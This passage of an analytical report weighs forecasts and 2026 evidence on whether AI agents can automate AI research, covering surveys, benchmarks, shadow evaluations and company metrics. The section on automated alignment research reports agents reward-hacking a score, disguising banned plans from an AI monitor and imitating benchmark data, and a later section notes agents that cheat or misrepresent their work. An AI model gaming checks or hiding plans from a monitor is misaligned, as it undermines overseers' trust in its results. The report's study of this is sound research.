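| Trend extrapolation | The fastest progress on FrontierMath is over | FrontierMath scores jump every couple of months |
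| Definition or measurement | Contest problems need only known techniques, and "substantially assist" is a high bar | Any meaningful help counts |

In one of the better arguments about obstacles, a panelist suggested that training a model to surpass human experts might be a different kind of problem from training it to match them, because reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be scored. In mathematics, proof-checking programs at least partly get around this. Research ideas have no equivalent check, as Field pointed out, so the argument applies better to AI research than to the question it was written for.

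Another panelist thought that AI would need new methods to produce insights that don't come from recombining known patterns, and expected most of the delay to come from researchers' reluctance to look beyond language models. If so, the obstacle is partly researchers' opinions, and it could weaken quickly if a different method visibly succeeded.

People who expected slow AI progress overall often cited limits on data, computing power or energy, and one called energy the "chief bottleneck". The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert nevertheless expects the capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, so the typical panelist doesn't expect an energy shortage to stop construction. That 2.6-fold growth could still be too little if each improvement in AI needs ten times as much computing power as the one before.

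The base rate for the prize problems implies a higher chance of a solution than the people citing it may realize. One solution in 25 years suggests a chance of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 18% within five years (1 − 0.96^5) and about 46% within fifteen (1 − 0.96^15). The median expert's forecast of 60% for 2040 is higher, even though it counts only solutions that involve AI. Most panelists must therefore have expected AI to raise the rate.

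Panelists also drew base rates from failed predictions. One wrote that Elon Musk had been talking about self-driving cars "for ages", and another called a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive about how much code AI would write "a fantastic dud". Like the record of hype cycles, these failures are a reason to distrust the dates companies predict, but they don't help forecasters choose more accurate ones.

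Panelists on both sides extended past trends, sometimes from the same few years. One thought that progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 didn't justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another found progress in the same period "qualitatively immense". A third used METR's time horizon and thought it was growing four- to tenfold every year. At fourfold growth, the time horizon would rise from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025 to about 190 hours by August 2028, or a little over a month of full-time work. This forecast can be checked every year, unlike a general impression of progress.

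A forecaster who doubts a measure can look like an AI skeptic to readers who see only the numbers. The institute asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, judged by their abstracts. Many panelists gave low numbers because they thought AI would become too ordinary to mention, as computers already have.

### Which obstacles the panel expects to last

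In the same survey, experts predicted what percentage of the panel would consider each of seven weaknesses a serious limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030.

| Weakness | Median prediction | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment | 50% | 30–75% |
| Limited ability to generalize | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
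| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

Several of the gaps that worried the AAAI panel, including factual errors and memory, are near the bottom. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its panelists largely agreed the memory problem is solvable and disagreed mainly about how soon and how completely. Some pointed to databases that a model can search and to agents that save their state. Others doubted that these would let an AI system work continuously for years as a human expert does.

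Metacognition ranks first. Here it means knowing the limits of one's knowledge, correcting one's mistakes and directing one's learning. AI research requires these abilities because a researcher who can't tell a doubtful result from a solid one may waste months building on the doubtful one. One panelist wrote, "I don't know how to solve this with RL" (reinforcement learning), and said the problem needed fundamental advances. The panelist didn't explain why current methods would fail, beyond not knowing a solution.

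Embodiment is almost as high, although it has little to do with research done on computers. So a panelist could expect AI to have serious limitations in 2030 and still expect it to automate most AI research by then.

### AGI by 2050, on a demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports forecasts of AGI from that spring. An AI system counts as AGI if it meets three conditions:

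- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

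The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree AGI exists this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance under that assumption must reach 62.5%, which happens around 2057 on a straight line between the institute's figures for 2050 and 2065. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians from separate questions.

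The words "every occupation" probably delay the date most, because the date depends on the last occupation to reach the standard, just as the date for HLMI depends on the hardest task. Requiring commercial availability could delay it further, because a company might use a research system internally for months before selling it. The panel would then need time to agree about what it had seen.

The definition is in one respect too easy to meet to show that AI research has been automated, because a system can fail at 10% of the tasks in an occupation and still qualify. If choosing research questions makes up less than 10% of an AI researcher's tasks, AGI could exist by this definition while people still chose the questions.

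The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for a narrower milestone, 20 years before their median date for AGI. The milestone is for AI to complete software tasks that take people eight hours, with 80% success. Superforecasters put it at 2028. The forecasts don't show where between 2030 and 2050 these experts would place the automation of AI research.

However, the definition doesn't explain why LEAP's date for AGI is eight years later than the 2042 that the Expert Survey found for HLMI in December 2024. LEAP's AGI excludes physical work and may cost more than a person, so it should be easier to achieve than HLMI. The two surveys asked different people in different ways, and either difference could explain the gap. The institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its post doesn't include the answers.

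### What the misses count against

After the coding survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) problems. The question asks for the best score, so the 2026 result will be at least 33%, more than double the median forecast of 14%. The median forecast for the end of 2030 was also 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that recent results suggest its median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. In an earlier study, the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

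The percentages make the coding result look more dramatic than it is. A reader commented on the post that the set has only 15 problems, so the median forecast amounts to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. The four best earlier models had solved only one problem each but three different problems between them, so the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose from three to five.

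Checking forecasts early also makes experts look too pessimistic. A forecast of the year's best score can be proved too low as soon as a system beats it, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends, so a count made partway through the year will include underestimates but no overestimates.

Forecasts for 2025, which has ended, look better. Epoch AI examined a separate survey for that year and found that the median forecast was basically right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It was fairly close on two other benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. After reading a few dozen rationales, Epoch AI guessed that some people had judged Cybench to be hard instead of extrapolating from past scores, and that others had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

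"The test is hard" can justify almost any number, so we learn little from a wrong forecast about whether the reason was true. The result can test a reason only if the reason implies something about it. Some forecasters wrote that the fastest progress on FrontierMath was over. If later gains were even faster, that would count against their reason as well as their numbers.

Some people who doubted that AI would solve a prize problem noted that models solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. High scores there would remove that evidence, but the doubters could still argue that prize problems, unlike benchmark problems, have no known answer.

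If AI solved a prize problem with current methods, the panelists who thought those methods couldn't do it would be wrong. Others gave low forecasts for 2027 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and a solution wouldn't change that reason.

A poor short-term record also doesn't show that someone's predicted dates for distant events are wrong. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had predicted the next few years well were no more likely than others to hold any particular long-term belief.

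A more specific problem is that METR's time horizon nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR then published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos.

Even the experts' forecast for 2026 implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. At that pace it would grow from 3.4 hours to eight by autumn 2027, but the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Together, the two medians imply that the horizon would take roughly two and a half to three years to double after 2026. An expert who believes both forecasts needs a reason for progress to slow that sharply, and a general memory of broken promises wouldn't explain why the slowdown should begin in 2027.

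## Tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research

One reason given in the interviews for expecting progress to slow after 2026 is that AI agents can carry out research but can't choose a worthwhile question, judge whether the results answer it, or change the project when they don't. People mostly argued about this from experience in 2025, but several teams gave agents research projects and graded the results during 2026, so there is now some evidence on both sides.

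### Two unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which it calls a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

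A common test is to submit machine-written papers to a conference, but reviewing is noisy. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A company can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

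Kirgis and colleagues used two NeurIPS submissions. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that works without the right answers for the new data, and that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

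Both agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had a virtual machine, web access, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for computing.

1. The authors wrote out the question and some background, without hinting at promising approaches.
2. The agent read the literature, proposed hypotheses and ran experiments. It could hand parts of the work to other agents.
3. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft criticized it, and so did outside AI reviewing tools. The agent then revised.
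4. The original authors scored the final paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

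### What the reviewers found wanting

The original authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the other paper a 1. They thought the agents' literature reviews were impressive and the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own starting hypotheses, but they objected to what the agents did next.

In the personality project, the agent chose five traits by hand, and its results did not hold up when it extended the work to ten. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it, so a high score might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The paper also acknowledged that the method was no better than an existing one in a fair comparison, and the reviewer questioned what it was for.

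In the other project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The alarm the agent recommended instead was similar to published methods. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

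The logs help explain how this happened. The agent on the personality project planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests, even though it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents then spent days refining weak results and finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. They also ignored the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review.

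The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgment about what counts as publishable, a lack of creativity once the first ideas failed, and an unwillingness to start again. Some coauthors think faulty reasoning is a better description than lack of creativity.

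To check whether the software around the model was at fault, the team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own Codex software. This agent did better at finding and using a real dataset with changing data, but it still ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

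### How far two cases can carry

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If an agent had a 30% chance of success on each question, which was the collaborators' median forecast, it would fail on both 49% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance would still fail on both 25% of the time. The chance of two failures falls below 5% only if the success rate is above about 78%. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol reused one of the two questions, so it tests another model but not another topic.

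The logs are better evidence than the count. All three runs went wrong in similar ways, and their scores were well below borderline. A shortage of resources doesn't explain the failures, at least in the two main runs, because the agents left so much unused and the reviewers criticized the choice of experiments more than the number.

The graders were not neutral, however. They knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several also coauthored the evaluation, and one belongs to the core team that designed it. That team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews, but kept one agent's paper and logs private because the original study was still unpublished.

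The study may also have pushed the agents toward bad papers by requiring them to submit something, whereas a researcher whose ideas had all failed could drop the project. The models tested are also no longer the best available. GPT-6 Astra came out after the study, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

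The task closely resembles the machine-written paper that respondents to the Expert Survey forecast for 2042. People who expect success in 2042 and people who expect it in 2028 would both have expected failure in mid-2026.

### A task with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a different kind of research task, and it did much better. Two of the three worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program. Each agent had to retrain a small language model to reduce one of ten bad behaviors, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief).

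For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, then proposed and briefly described a method. A separate AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could see every score and build on each other's code.

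The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The program then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. An agent that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

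On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities.

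Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided. The people submitted one-shot ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. If human and machine ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 machine ideas and about four human ones would come from a machine about 97% of the time. The machines would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time, under the oversimplified assumption that the ideas are independent. So the result is only weak evidence that an agent's typical idea is better than a person's.

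The study by Chen and colleagues is much stronger evidence that an agent may not need better ideas. Research taste matters less when tests are quick and their results are clear, and each test here took half an hour and produced a numerical result. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no noticeable difference.

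### Why the score matters so much

The same model produced two rejected papers and ten successful sets of methods, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference.

| | Open-ended questions | Scored failures |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | The authors of the original papers | The experimenters |
| How an agent learned that an idea had failed | From small tests it designed itself and from AI reviews | From a score, after about 30 minutes of training |
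| Number of ideas tried | Six approaches in one project | About 150 methods per failure |
| What decided whether the work was good enough | The agent's own judgment, until the authors graded it | The score |

With a score, the agents didn't have to make many of the judgments that the agents in the shadow evaluation made badly. They could see at once when an idea had failed, which gave them a reason to drop it and try another. An agent that gives up too early on its best hypothesis also does little harm if four others are working on the same problem and can see its results.

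Before the agents started, people had used their judgment to create that score. They decided which failures mattered, looked for benchmarks that measured each one in different ways, and validated them. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark instead of several, the improvements did not carry over to other tests. So the agents seemed not to need research taste partly because people had already used their own to choose the benchmarks.

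The speed of each trial also matters. If each trial took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need three months to try 150 methods, and they would gain much more from choosing well which ones to try. Chen and colleagues expect slow trials to be a problem in studying failures that appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days.

When research is judged by a clear score, agents can also cheat to raise it. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Other agents tried to disguise a banned plan or wrote training data that imitated the benchmark. The team reported no methods from these attempts, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

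Errors can do more damage in research that nobody can score reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't safe. This is more a reason to distrust automated research than to expect it late, but it might lead a cautious company to keep people involved for longer.

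In another test, closer to a company's real work, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The agent's result was therefore close to that of Anthropic's own staff, but the audit covered only the failures that the agent was trying to fix.

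### Papers and replications

Other tests show a similar split. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024, and had saturated it fifteen months later. The survey's forecast date for replicating a study was 2035, but benchmarks can be easier than the survey's task. CORE-Bench, for example, gives agents the original code and data, so they don't have to work out what the researchers did from the paper alone.

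There is less evidence that AI agents can write new papers. Of the three workshop papers that Sakana submitted in 2025, one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology reported that its system, Zochi, had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. But people helped to prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers. Zochi would have come close to the survey's task if it had done all the work itself, though one acceptance doesn't show how many attempts it took.

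Kirgis and colleagues list dozens of other evaluations, and a program or another AI system scores most of them. In some, agents compete in data science contests, extend published code, or redesign the software they run on. These evaluations cover more tasks than a shadow evaluation can, and other teams can repeat them. But the results can't settle the dispute about judgment, because someone decided in advance what a good answer would look like.

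Two less formal tests suggest that the problems in the shadow evaluation weren't limited to those two questions. In an open-ended AI Village project, agents tried to train a model, and poor choice of data was again a main cause of failure. Epoch AI had leading models, including Opus 4.8, play a complex board game 30 times and write down what they learned. The models didn't improve, which also supports the earlier worry about systems that don't learn after training.

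### What the companies measure

AI companies have far more evidence than any outside team because their agents work on real research every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the announcement is consistent with the view that agents can carry out research but not choose its direction.

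According to OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successes between January and July 2026 on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If the agents had succeeded on 60% of tasks of that length, for instance, they would have done so without help on fewer than 30%. An intervention could be anything from making a brief correction to rescuing a failing attempt, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two.

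Another AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. It is usually harder to tell whether a judgment about a research direction was right than whether a bug fix worked, so the published success rates are probably least informative about the kind of work that skeptics have in mind.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share. This supports the objection less than it seems to, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. A decision to abandon a project takes only a few words, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made every decision.

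Anthropic instead measures AI's role in its own AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a piece of work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

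None of the work reached AL5, where a system would also identify the problem and decide what needed doing. The rise to 26% shows agents very quickly taking over more of the execution, but it isn't evidence that they choose what to work on, because a person still writes the prompt.

The index comes from internal records such as Slack messages, and the field has no standard way to measure this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but it measures Claude's share of the work rather than how fast the work gets done.

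Anthropic separately estimated the effect on its overall pace and concluded that it fell well short of a doubling. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood thinks speeding up labor about fivefold would be enough. It interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as implying about eightfold.

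These estimates are closer together than they sound. In the simple model of the ten-week project, where faster labor doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, each estimate corresponds to a particular split between labor and waiting.

| Gain in labor needed to double the pace | Whose estimate | Implied share of project time spent on labor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Redwood Research | 63% |
| 8 times | AI Futures Project | 57% |
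| 40 times | Anthropic | 51% |

If labor took half of a project's time or less, no gain in labor productivity could double the pace. When labor's share is just above half, a small change in that share greatly changes the gain needed. The disagreement between fivefold and fortyfold may therefore depend on whether researchers spend nearly two-thirds of a project working or only a little over half. METR's estimate of the overall speedup at Anthropic covers too wide a range to settle the disagreement.

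### The case that automation may be near

In September 2026, 22 researchers and policy specialists wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. The 22 include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, but 13 list a university affiliation. Among those 13 are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and Andrew Barto, some of the best-known academics in the field.

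The list doesn't show what academics in general believe, since people choose whether to sign a paper. Some of the 13 also work in other fields, such as economics and philosophy. Still, the list makes it hard to describe the dispute as universities against companies, even though the academics interviewed in 2025 were the more skeptical group.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Most of it happens on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. Automating it would give an AI company a large advantage over its competitors, and these companies have detailed data on how their own researchers work. The paper also cites recent trends in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. By some tentative extrapolations, AI systems would be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

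That extrapolation has the same weakness as the time horizon, which is measured on tasks that a program can score. Months of open-ended work may be very different for an agent from months of scored work. In the shadow evaluation, agents failed at a single question from each paper, although they could do all the engineering it required.

Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. If this evidence of judgment holds up widely, it weakens the strongest part of the objection. But predicting which of several proposals will score higher is easier than noticing, in the middle of a project, that every current approach is a dead end. The agents in the shadow evaluation carried on even though they had reviews indicating that something was wrong.

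The authors concede a good deal about present systems. Agents sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Good benchmark scores don't always make people more productive. The paper also lists four kinds of friction that could slow AI progress even as automation advances:

- New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
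- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- Some tasks may be hard to automate.
- Some steps take a long time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

Hard-to-automate tasks matter most for the objection about choosing and judging research, and the evidence on them is poor. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has the data to show which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. They cite a theoretical model in which automating both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks if it happened fast enough, but the model can't show whether it will.

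The paper's main calculation starts after full automation, so it can't support an early date for it either. The calculation depends on r, roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labor. If better software lets a company run proportionally more artificial researchers, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling of labor leads to more than one further doubling, and slows down when r is below 1.

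Using central estimates from three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the next two would take about 3.4 and 2.6 months, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for r extends well below 1. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and data. A skeptic can therefore accept the formula and still reject the conclusion that growth will be explosive.

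### What remains of the objection

Some versions of the objection no longer fit the evidence. Agents can do the engineering of a research project, including most of the repairs. They can also propose sensible hypotheses, since the experts in the shadow evaluation found the agents' first ideas much like their own. And at least in safety training, agents don't need an experienced researcher to point them in the right direction once people have built a good set of benchmarks.

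Skeptics can still defend a narrower claim, that on a question without a score, the agents of mid-2026 accepted thin evidence, abandoned their best ideas too early and didn't start again when reviewers told them that the work was poor. The evidence comes from only two questions and a few related tests, but it is direct and matches what researchers had predicted. Skeptics would have to give up this claim if newer agents wrote acceptable papers on a good number of unpublished questions, as judged by the original authors.

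Skeptics have a harder time explaining why present methods won't remove the problem. Their best explanation is that open-ended research has no answer key to train on. Yet the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the experts. If the AI reviewers' verdicts are reliable, developers could use them as a score and train agents to write papers that pass. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't test it, because both papers in their study were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Researchers could test the same reviewers' reliability by giving them some papers that experts would accept and some that experts would reject.

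The strength of the objection also depends on how much frontier AI development relies on open-ended questions rather than on improving a known measure, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If it relies mostly on improving known measures, a company could automate most of its progress with agents that are still poor at open-ended questions. People would then choose the problems and build the benchmarks, which neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues asked their agents to do.
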